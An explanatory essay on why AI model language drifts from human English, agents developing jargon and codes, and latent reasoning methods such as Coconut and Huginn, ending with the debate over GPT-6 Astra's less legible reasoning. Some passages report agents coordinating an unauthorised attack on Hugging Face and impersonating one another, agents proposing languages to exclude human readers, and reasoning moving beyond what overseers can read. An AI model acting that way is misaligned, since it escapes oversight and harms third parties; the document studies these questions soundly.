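A chain of thought is mainly for the model's own use, so making it readable may be a low priority. But people have similar complaints about the text that models write for them. Users of Anthropic's models call the models' style "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied 14 models, nine at or near the frontier and five small open ones. They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 school essays. Another language model played the user in the conversations and coding sessions. They then counted features that, according to earlier research, make sentences harder for people to process.

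| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader down |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The clause has an unusual word order and nothing marks its start |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun and has to reinterpret it |
| Thing doing what only living things do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use whether a subject is alive to work out the sentence |
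| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long gap between linked words | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | The reader has to remember "cat" until "is" |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

Clark and colleagues tested whether the subject matter required these features by translating each sentence into Japanese and back. This should change the wording but keep the content, so if a feature becomes less common, the model could have expressed the same thing without it. Rare word pairs became less common for nearly all the frontier models, and the same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that".

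Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this method is biased, because translation programs replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote it. A good novelist's sentences would probably lose rare word pairs too. The comparison with human writing is therefore important. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more inanimate subjects with lively verbs, and more rare word sequences, than the human writers did. But that part of the comparison rests on essays by American school students, who may use a narrower range of words than most adult writers. Clark and colleagues also counted features without timing any readers, so they have shown that the models' prose contains known obstacles, but not how much those obstacles slow people down.

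The best clue to the cause comes from Olmo 3, because its developers released versions from different stages of training. The gap between the original text and its round-trip translation was smallest in the version with only pretraining, larger in the chatbot and largest in the reasoning model. The reasoning model has only 7 billion weights, yet the effects were as large as in the frontier models, so the later stages of training are a more likely cause than size.

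Clark and colleagues suspect that a model's language moves away from ours because training pressures it to be brief. People balance what is easy to say against what is easy to understand, because a sentence fails if nobody understands it. A model rewarded for working code has no reader who needs to understand its text, and the amount it can write is limited. To test this pressure, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into English sentences. Both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" counted as correct, but in some runs the model lost a little reward for each token.

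Without any restraint on how far the model could move from its original habits, even the smallest length penalty made it drop "that" more than 98% of the time. People use both versions and choose between them according to context. When the researchers added a restraint, the change was more gradual, as a formula predicts:

odds of the short version after training = odds before × e^(λΔ/β)

Here λ is the penalty per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the strength of the restraint. Suppose a model originally uses each version half the time. If β is 0.04 and the short version saves one token, a penalty of 0.01 per token should raise its share to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 should raise it to 92%.

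The habit also spread to phrases the model hadn't practised, such as "sure the door was locked" in place of "sure that the door was locked". It spread much less to unrelated constructions, changing only one of the four that the researchers tried. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only when there was no restraint. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar. It doesn't explain why a conversation would loop back on itself, or show that the companies behind the frontier models used such a penalty.

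The trend does not always go in one direction. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features, and clearly lower on eight of them. A newer model's prose can evidently be easier to read, whether or not its private reasoning is.

### Shorthand, habit or imitation?

Brevity is an attractive explanation for models' odd language because it would make that language useful. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) shows that compressed language could be useful. Its method, BabelTele, prompts models to rewrite text with many abbreviations and symbols, without regard for human readability. People often find the result hard to read, but models can still answer questions about it and recover details. Because this takes only a prompt, models seem able to use a dense shorthand without special training.

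But a lot of drifted reasoning is long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, a fine-tuned Llama model worked out an order of shoes with "He bought 2 * 3 = 6 pairs". The RLVR version began, "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes", and took far longer to reach the same total, so a need to save space doesn't explain why its wording drifted from normal English.

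Habit explains such cases better. RLVR usually gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. If a clumsy phrase appears in a few more right answers than wrong ones, training makes it more common, and it then appears in still more right answers. In Clark and colleagues' runs with neither a length penalty nor a restraint, the model's use of the shorter version ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%. Both versions earned the same reward, so the result depended on the random numbers used in training. The same process could explain why each of Sullivan and Koller's runs drifted in its own direction.

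A model may also have learned its apparent shorthand from people. Pretraining data is full of code comments, lecture notes and hurried messages, and a model could imitate their clipped style without making its text as efficient as possible. People have long used abbreviations and symbols like BabelTele's. If imitation is the main explanation, readers who know those kinds of writing should understand the model's text fairly well, and it should be no denser than human notes. Imitation seems a plausible explanation for Claudish but a poor one for "Ear illusions".

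Some of the difficulty may also come from readers' inexperience. A doctor's notes look illegible to most people because they haven't learned the conventions, and Sullivan and Koller's chatbots had no chance to learn the habits of the models they were reading. Practice might remove much of this difficulty. It would probably help less when linked words are far apart, because that strains a reader's memory even in a familiar style. Researchers could test the effect of practice by having people read one model's reasoning for a few hours, testing them on new passages, and checking whether their plain-English versions still lead the model to the right answer.

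I think habit and chance currently explain more of the drift in models' reasoning than efficiency does, while brevity is a better-supported explanation for the drift in their prose.

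## Do models invent languages when they talk to one another?

RLVR can change the wording of a single model, but a shared code needs at least two models to develop. For at least twenty years, researchers have watched simple programs develop shared words. In 2026, newspapers reported that groups of AI agents, built on models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, were inventing languages too.

The word "language" in these reports can mean three things. A new language has its own words and its own rules for combining them, and an outsider must learn both. A jargon keeps the grammar of an existing language but gives some words special meanings, as cricketers do with "slip" and "silly point", so an outsider needs only a glossary. A compression drops whatever the reader can fill in, as people did in telegrams, and an outsider may be able to read a good one without help.

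### Agents that start with no language

The classic experiment is a signalling game. A sender sees an object and transmits a symbol with no fixed meaning, and a receiver must pick that object out of several. If the sender happens to transmit symbol 3 for a red circle and the receiver picks the red circle, both get a reward that makes them more likely to repeat those choices. Symbol 3 gradually comes to mean a red circle.

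Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, of OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, let agents develop symbols while cooperating in a simulated space. Templeton describes the results as systematic and roughly grammatical in *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language*, and adds that the agents used a kind of body language. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents that each know only part of a grid world have to find food together. Their codes are compositional, meaning that the parts of a message contribute separately to its meaning, and the agents can refer to things that are not in front of them.

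These are the clearest cases of new languages, because the agents had never been exposed to a human one. The languages are also very small, since the agents have nothing to communicate about except the objects and actions in their game.

In 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents on human descriptions of pictures, then had them play the same kind of game and rewarded them only for winning. The agents' words could drift away from their English meanings.

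SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes a similar case at Facebook in 2017. Researchers were training two agents to negotiate over a set of items, but did not reward them for writing grammatical English. The agents' messages turned into repetitive strings, though the agents still negotiated well with them. The researchers wanted humanlike messages, so they changed the training. Newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in a panic because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, then a researcher at Facebook, spent considerable effort correcting the story.

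The strings may still have carried information. For example, two agents could come to treat a word repeated five times as a request for five items. But that would be broken English with a way to show quantity, which is far less than a language.

### How a group settles on a word

Without anyone in charge, a community needs some way to agree on words. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reviews twenty years of work on this problem using a model called the naming game. In its standard form, two agents meet and one names an object, using a word it knows or inventing one if it knows none. If the listener also knows the word, both agents forget every other word they had for the object. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list. Many words circulate at first, but successful exchanges eliminate competing words until the whole group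 uses the same one.

Baronchelli and Damon Centola tried a version with people in 2015. The two people in each pair named the same face, earned a reward if their names matched, and could see only their partner's choice. One name took over the whole group when anyone could be paired with anyone, but different names could survive in different parts of the network when each person met only certain others.

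In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar experiment with language models, which also settled on shared conventions. They found that a group could develop a strong preference for one option even when its members, tested alone, had none, so one could not predict the group's convention by studying a single model.

A language needs more than one agreed name, so other researchers have asked models to use whole artificial vocabularies. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of models learned made-up words that had no internal pattern, then used them in a signalling game. The words gained some structure with use, which allowed the pairs to communicate successfully.

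*From Signals to Structure* (2026) starts with even less. The sender may use only fixed-length messages made from a few letters, not natural language. In one sample round, it sends "A B A" and attaches a short English note about which object the code refers to. How the models store past rounds matters more than how many different messages the letters allow, which makes sense because the models must remember a code to use it. But the instructions tell the sender to give each object its own code and reuse it, so the models did not come up with the idea of having a code. They can also explain their code in English.

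People can learn such vocabularies too. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) paired 15 people with a language model in a similar game. The pairs communicated successfully, and nine of the people thought their partner was human. Languages that models developed among themselves differed somewhat from human languages, for example in how often one word had several meanings. Languages that people and models developed together were closer to human languages.

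### Phrases in a simulated town

In all these experiments, communication was the task. Emergence World, a simulation run by the New York company Emergence, is more interesting because nobody asked its agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first season of a platform where agents lived in a simulated town with New York's weather and had access to real news. They talked, voted on rules and used more than 120 tools. Each agent had a record of past events, a diary, and notes on its relationships with the others.

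The language findings come from the second season, which had eight worlds of ten agents each and ran for 16 days. Seven worlds used a single model and the eighth a mixture. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, gives the meanings of several phrases that spread:

| Phrase | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clean null" | GPT-5.5 | A confirmed absence of any signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
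| "name-first" | Claude Opus 4.8 | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

Agents used another phrase, "the ledger remembers", about 5,000 times to warn that past actions would count against you. If all ten agents in that world lasted the full 16 days, each used it about 31 times a day on average.

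The share of messages that the company's researchers could not understand reached about 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world, but stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds almost throughout. SmarterArticles traces the most repeated phrase, "the ledger remembers", to the Mistral agents, whose world was one of the easiest to understand. A group can evidently develop a lot of shared vocabulary without becoming hard to follow.

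Some of the strange sentences make sense once you know the terms. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" are independent reviewers, so the paper had been through three reviews and improved with each. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding an asset, a natural subject in a town with its own currency and central bank. "Ghosted" is slang for "ignored without explanation". The sentence is still obscure, but people use every word in it.

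This is jargon by the tests of vocabulary and grammar, because the agents gave new meanings to English words and used them in English sentences. An outsider also has a good chance of learning it. The platform runs existing models through their providers' ordinary interfaces, so their weights presumably don't change while they run in the town. A new phrase can therefore last only in messages, diaries and other records that the agents reread, which people can read too.

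The headline's claim that the agents were shutting humans out goes beyond the evidence. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown the agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. Some messages were compressed, others relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. Messages in that last group may have been counted as unreadable because they meant very little. To show that a phrase such as "mouthless action-change" worked as a code, researchers would need to find that other agents responded to it consistently and appropriately.

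Emergence also ran each world only once, so the differences between models could be partly luck. When SmarterArticles wrote about the experiment in September 2026, Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check the counts or try to decipher the unreadable messages.

### Shorthand under pressure

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a free platform for studying this in a more controlled way. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and their colleagues built it to let researchers repeat the same scenario and change one condition at a time.

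In one scenario, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent can see the patient's symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine. A second agent is a doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse while they exchange symptoms and instructions, so short messages help, and repeating the task gives the agents a chance to agree on abbreviations. In another scenario, a game of spotting differences, agents under similar pressure developed their own language over a series of rounds. According to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), teams can stop using English altogether.

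Time pressure would explain why agents start to shorten their messages. Suppose one of two agents first writes "the left side has turned blue and it is humming" and later cuts this to "L blue hum". A newcomer could still guess the meaning. If the pair then shortens it to "7" because it was the seventh case they had seen, knowing English won't help, and the newcomer must learn the code from past messages. Agents repeating a task could move from the first stage to the second without ever deciding to invent a language.

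GlossoGen lets researchers study how agents pass a language on to newcomers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also want a person to be able to step in for an agent when necessary. Researchers could test whether outsiders can learn the language by putting a person in the doctor's place halfway through, with only the earlier messages to learn from. That would be a much better test than asking readers whether the language looks strange.

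Agents have also developed conventions outside games. During evaluations by OpenAI, many agents found a shared message board and used it to coordinate, among other things, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Baronchelli's summary of an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, the agents agreed on ways to identify themselves, leave messages for one another and share resources, and words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" came to affect what they did. After some agents impersonated others, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The vocabulary was ordinary English, and anyone could have learned it by reading the board. It still helped the agents organise something nobody had authorised, so a group's activities can be dangerous even when people can read its language.

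On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents have proposed new languages, some of them meant to keep human readers out. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares the alarm over such posts with the reaction to Facebook's negotiating agents. A proposal becomes a language only when other agents use it and understand one another, and a post announcing an alphabet isn't evidence of that. Most measured differences between Moltbook and human forums are more ordinary. For example, *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that words expressing emotion made up 4.3% of the text in Moltbook posts and 7.6% in Reddit posts.

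### Codes made to order

Engineers sometimes want models to stop writing for people, because shorter messages cost less. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had models invent compact notations for reasoning. Their procedure resembles selective breeding:

1. Show a model some solved problems and ask it to design a notation that uses as few tokens as possible without losing accuracy.
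2. Try each notation on new problems.
3. Give the model the shortest correct answers, together with the notations that produced them, and ask for improved versions.
4. Keep the best notations unchanged and repeat.

Each notation comes with a card that lists its symbols, a small grammar, and rules for using them. For a new problem, the model picks one or more notations from the collection.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B's average answer shrank from 845 tokens to 206, while its accuracy stayed at about 89%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, its answers shrank by only about half, and its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.2%. Pei and colleagues report a three- to sixfold reduction overall, but their main results, covering four models and seven tests, range from about 1.6-fold to 5-fold. These figures leave out the card, which adds 500 to 2,000 tokens for the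 model to read. A system can store the processed card and reuse it, and reading is faster than writing, but for a single short answer the card could take more computation than it saves.

Pei and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how short the reasoning can get:

average tokens ≥ information needed about the answer ÷ most information one token can add

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the model must be right 90% of the time. Their formula puts the information needed at about 1.37 bits. If a token can add at most 0.01 bits, the reasoning needs at least 137 tokens on average. A denser notation that raises this to 0.04 bits per token lowers the minimum to about 34 tokens. Inventing a notation can therefore shorten the reasoning by fitting more information into each token, but the model still needs the same 1.37 bits.

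These notations come closer to a new language than the phrases in Emergence World, since they have listed symbols and a grammar. But anyone who can read the card can learn one, much as students learn algebra. Pei and colleagues avoid claiming that the languages are independent of human ones. The models had already learned mathematical notation and human abbreviations, and selection worked on that material, so a critic could fairly call the result recombination.

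BabelTele, the dense shorthand from the previous section, needs no card and can mix words from several languages with emojis. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* reports that BabelTele kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. The text is much harder for a model to predict than normal writing. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was about 10 on the original passages and about 12 on ordinary summaries, but 209 on the BabelTele versions. University students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the originals.

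If each model had a private language, it should read its own BabelTele best. The researchers tested this by having models answer questions about passages that other models had compressed. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the reading models answered correctly.

| Reader | Original text | DeepSeek's version | Gemini's version | GPT's version | Claude's version | Kimi's version |
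|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 70.6 |

DeepSeek and Gemini both did better with GPT's text than with their own, and all three readers did worst with Kimi's. Accuracy clearly depends a great deal on which model wrote the text, partly because some models compress much more than others. In a separate test, Gemini removed more than 95% of the text and GPT about 75%. The table also shows that the 99.5% figure does not hold for every pair of models, since DeepSeek lost about a quarter of its accuracy when reading Kimi's version.

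So BabelTele is a compression, though not only of English. Its words and symbols come from human writing, and a model from another company can often expand them without being trained to. This is probably because the models all know many human languages and notations, a combination few human readers know.

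## Can models reason without words, and does it help?

A model that writes in a shorthand like BabelTele still writes tokens. In latent reasoning, a model instead carries its work from one step to the next in activations and produces text only to report results. Researchers have built small models that do this, and in September 2026 OpenAI released a leading model that reportedly does a little more of its reasoning this way. Whether that is an improvement depends on why written steps help.

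### What a written step buys

A layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If we count each layer as one step, a model with 64 layers, such as the larger Olmo 3, can take at most 64 steps in a row before it produces a token. Researchers call this limit the model's serial depth.

Suppose a problem takes 500 steps that must happen in order, with no shortcut, and each layer of a 64-layer model can do one step. The model can't finish in a single pass. But if it writes down its progress after each pass, that token enters at the bottom layer and the model can do another 64 steps, so eight passes are enough. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cite William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal among the theorists who have shown that written steps widen the range of problems a model can solve.

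Filler text doesn't have this effect. Filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 100 helped Claude Opus 4.5 with arithmetic. Because those numbers contain none of the model's own results, they let it do more work in parallel but not a longer chain of steps. Jacob Pfau and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that filler made of dots worked well only on problems that split into parts a model can do at the same time.

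### How much fits through a token?

In the 500-step example, the model has to fit its progress into a handful of tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most

log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits

If the model has 8,192 activations for each token and the computer stores each one in 16 bits, they can hold

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

which is about 7,400 times as much. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a real model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 5,280 activations. One of its tokens carries at most 16 bits, so a single activation has room for as much as a whole token.

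These figures measure storage space, and a model can use only a small part of it. Earlier layers have to encode information in the activations in a form that later layers can extract, and tiny differences between activations usually don't affect the later computation. There is a similar gap between the storage space and usable capacity of weights. Each weight commonly takes up 16 or 32 bits, but Morris and colleagues found that models could memorise only about 3.6 bits per weight.

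The comparison also exaggerates what a model loses by writing. When a standard model generates the next token, attention still lets it use the activations of earlier tokens, layer by layer. Only information going from the upper layers back to the lower ones has to pass through the written token. Still, if a model could use 1% of the 131,072 bits, that would be as much information as about 74 tokens carry, so the approach is worth trying.

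### Feeding the activations back in

The best-known attempt is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta. Coconut works like this:

1. The model reads the question, and a special marker switches it to latent mode.
2. It computes the final activations for the last position as usual, but doesn't turn them into a token.
3. Those activations, called a continuous thought, become the input for the next position.
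4. After a fixed number of thoughts, another marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

Each thought passes through all the layers, so it adds as much serial depth as a written token would.

A model can't do this without training, because it has only ever received tokens as input. Suppose the question is how many pens there are in three boxes of four, plus five loose ones. The model first learns to write "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", then the answer. In the next stage of training, continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model has to write the second step without having seen "12". Later, thoughts replace both steps. Training scores only the text that remains, so a thought only has to contain whatever helps the model write what comes next, and doesn't have to encode the step it replaces.

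Later methods change how the model learns or what it feeds back. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a model that reasons in continuous thoughts to match the activations of a "teacher" that reasons in text, at chosen points in the reasoning. Soft Thinking, which *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) summarises, stays closer to words. If the model gives "left" a 60% probability and "right" 40%, its next input is a blend of the two words in those proportions. SwiReasoning needs no extra training and switches between text and latent steps as the model's uncertainty changes. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a method that starts with a fixed number of slots and refines them all together, rather than producing thoughts one after another.

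### Several paths in one thought

Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can keep several possibilities open, which a single written step can't. For example, a small map has one-way roads from S to A and B, from A to C, from B to D and E, from E to G, and from F to H, and no others. The question is whether someone starting at S can reach G or H.

A written search that tries one route at a time might go to A, then C, and hit a dead end. It goes back and tries B, then D, and hits another. Finally it tries E and reaches G, after naming six places. A thought could instead be a list of numbers, one for each place, with a 1 for every place the search has just reached. At each step, the model would follow every road out of those places at once.

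| Thought | A | B | C | D | E | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three thoughts are enough, and the last one contains G but not H. A real model could represent each place as a pattern across many activations and add the patterns together, with larger weights for the more promising places. It wouldn't reserve one number for each place. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues worked out the theory in 2025. According to Hao and colleagues' summary of it, continuous thoughts can be more efficient than written ones on some tasks because one thought can hold several paths added together, or "in superposition".

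The thought in this example holds the places reached but not the routes to them, so the model would have to reconstruct the route if someone asked for it. A model could also keep its options open in text, doing the same search by writing "A or B", then "C, D or E", then "G". This takes more tokens, and the number grows quickly. If every place has three roads out and they never meet, the fifth step alone has 243 places to list. As the number of places grows, the patterns in a continuous thought would eventually become hard to tell apart too.

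To test whether Coconut searches like this, Hao and colleagues gave it puzzles about invented categories, with rules such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. When the researchers made the model switch to text after one thought, the most probable next step was "lempus", at 33%. After two thoughts, the most probable was "rorpus", at 87%, which the model could reach from "grimpus", another of the four. A model that had already chosen "lempus" would have missed that route.

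The case for parallel search is suggestive, but an ordinary model also assigns probability to several words before it picks one, and we don't usually call that a search. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) still describes the parallel search as a hypothesis.

### Do the thoughts do the reasoning?

Hao and colleagues also compared Coconut with written reasoning and with several control versions, all based on GPT-2. The table shows the percentage of answers each got right. "Gradual training" means starting with written steps and removing them one at a time. A pause token is the same marker every time, so it can't carry a result from one step to the next as a continuous thought does.

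| What comes between question and answer | School maths (GSM8K) | Simple logic (ProntoQA) | Logic with many false trails (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Continuous thoughts, gradual training | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens, gradual training | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Nothing, gradual training | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Continuous thoughts, no gradual training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
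| Nothing, no gradual training | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA, which people often cite in favor of latent reasoning, came from the training schedule. Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points, but a model with nothing between question and answer did nearly as well after the same gradual training. These puzzles therefore provide little evidence that the latent thoughts were needed. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles' difficulty may not come from a shortage of computation.

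The maths column is better evidence that the thoughts help. Accuracy was ten points higher with thoughts than with pause tokens, and it rose when the researchers used two thoughts for each written step instead of one. When they turned the first thought into tokens, it often matched an intermediate value in the calculation. Written reasoning was still nearly nine points more accurate than Coconut, but Coconut was faster, needing about 8 tokens or thoughts per problem compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning.

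*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), a later study, is more sceptical. It disturbed Coconut's thoughts and found that the answers changed little. It concludes that the thoughts act mainly as placeholders while the rest of the network computes the answer, and that they tend to pick up shortcuts, such as superficial features that happen to go along with the right answer. This fits the logic results well but the maths results less well, because a placeholder should do no better than a pause token. The answers could also have changed little because a thought stores the same information in several places and so survives some damage. The more convincing test is to swap in a thought from another problem and see whether the answer changes to match, as Dumas and colleagues did with concepts.

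### Running the same layers again

Coconut adds extra positions to the text. With recurrent depth, the model stays at the same position and runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Geiping and colleagues built a model of this kind called Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights and only eight layers:

1. Two layers turn the text so far into activations.
2. A block of four layers takes these activations together with a second list of numbers, which starts out random, and updates the second list.
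3. The same four layers run again on the updated list. The activations from step 1 go in afresh each time, so the model doesn't lose track of the question.
4. After the last loop, two more layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so the finished model works with few or many loops.

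Training the model to use the loops took three attempts. In the first, the activations for all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the results of its earlier loops, and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. The table shows the accuracy of the model from the third attempt on SciQ, which largely tests recall of scientific facts, and on the ARC challenge set, which has harder science questions. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

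| Loops | Layers of computation | SciQ | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 91.5% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.6% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 38.2% |

Recall stopped improving after about 16 loops, but accuracy on the harder questions was still rising at 32. On the ARC questions, the model also benefited from more loops when the prompt contained more worked examples. It stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, and after 32 with 25 or more. On prompts involving numbers, the activations sometimes moved in circles from one loop to the next. This resembles the small network that added by rotating angles, but a circular path alone doesn't show that Huginn uses the same method.

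Geiping and colleagues tested how much the loops contributed by training an otherwise identical model that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training each, the looped model solved 9.0% of the GSM8K maths problems and the single-pass model solved 1.8%. But the looped model did 132 layers of computation for each token and the other did eight, so the result shows that extra computation helps, but not that looping is the best way to use it. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. The fully trained Huginn solved 34.8% of the problems, while OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights and five times as much training data, solved 61.9%.

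These maths results also involved reasoning in words. The prompts contained worked examples with written reasoning, so the loops added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it. Geiping and colleagues see no conflict between the two.

Looping saves space because the layers share their weights and, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, the text doesn't get longer as it does with written steps or pause tokens. But it takes time, since each loop has to wait for the one before. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for every loop, which can take too much memory for small devices. Huginn could avoid much of this by overwriting old entries, without doing worse on a test of conversation. A newer model, Nanbeige 4.2, runs its 22 layers just twice. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, its developers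 found that further passes barely improved the model but made training much slower. Huginn's 32 loops may therefore be far more than a practical system needs.

### Sending activations to another model

Models that work together usually send one another text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Interlat, a method in which the sender passes on its final activations instead. Agents using Interlat outperformed both a single agent and a baseline fine-tuned to reason in text. Further training to compress the messages made the system up to 24 times faster while keeping its performance competitive.

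The method also worked between different models, even though each model arranges its activations in its own way and one model's activations would normally be unusable by another. Du and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, and it doesn't show that groups of agents would generally do better without text. But Interlat messages are further from human language than the codes in the previous section, because they contain no words or symbols that a person could look up in a glossary, as they could with "L blue hum".

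### What words are good for

Written steps beat Coconut on school maths even though a token can hold far less information than a continuous thought. One likely reason is that writing corrects small errors. Suppose a model has to keep the number 7 in its activations for 20 steps, and each step adds 0.05. It ends up with 8. If the model instead writes the number down every five steps, the value drifts only to 7.25 before being written as "7", the nearest token, and the next step starts from exactly 7. For the same reason, digital recordings can be copied many times without picking up the hiss that builds up on copied tapes.

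Rounding can also do harm. If the number has drifted to 7.6 by the time the model writes it, the text will have "8", with no sign that the value was uncertain. Hao and colleagues similarly object that written reasoning commits a model to one path too early. Latent methods can limit errors in other ways. Huginn, for example, receives the question again on every loop, which helps it settle on the same result from different random starting points.

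Another advantage of words is that people have written vast numbers of explanations and solved problems, while no comparable collection of continuous thoughts exists. Coconut depends on that writing. Without gradual training on written steps, it did slightly worse on school maths than a model that answered directly, and much worse on simple logic. CODI also relies on a teacher that reasons in text. Huginn is a partial exception because it learned to use its loops from ordinary pretraining, with no special examples of reasoning, but that pretraining still consisted of predicting text that people had written.

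Words are also easier to train on. When a model learns from a written solution, the computer already has every token and can process them all at once. With continuous thoughts, it has to compute each one before starting the next, so six thoughts take seven passes. Reinforcement learning is harder too, because RLVR needs attempts that differ and tokens whose probabilities it can raise. A Coconut model always produces the same thoughts for the same question, and those thoughts have no probabilities. Researchers have begun to look for solutions, but a developer who already has a working method for text needs a good reason to switch.

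Developers therefore have more reason to add some latent computation to written reasoning than to replace written reasoning with it, and OpenAI appears to have combined the two in GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its reasoning. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

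Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* notes that Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

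If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still needs words for long problems. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, but if it had 100 layers, Astra could do at most 200 layers of computation before each token, while a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would allow 200,000. Raschka thinks the alarm is largely hype because a model that runs 22 layers twice does about as much hidden computation as an ordinary model with 44 layers, and adding layers doesn't alarm people.

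*What is neuralese?*, an essay written the day after the report, objects that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's figure, and that the depth may be a setting rather than a fixed limit. An adjustable depth is realistic, since Huginn's developers can run the same weights with four loops or 64. Whether Astra would benefit from more loops depends on how OpenAI trained it, which the company hasn't disclosed.

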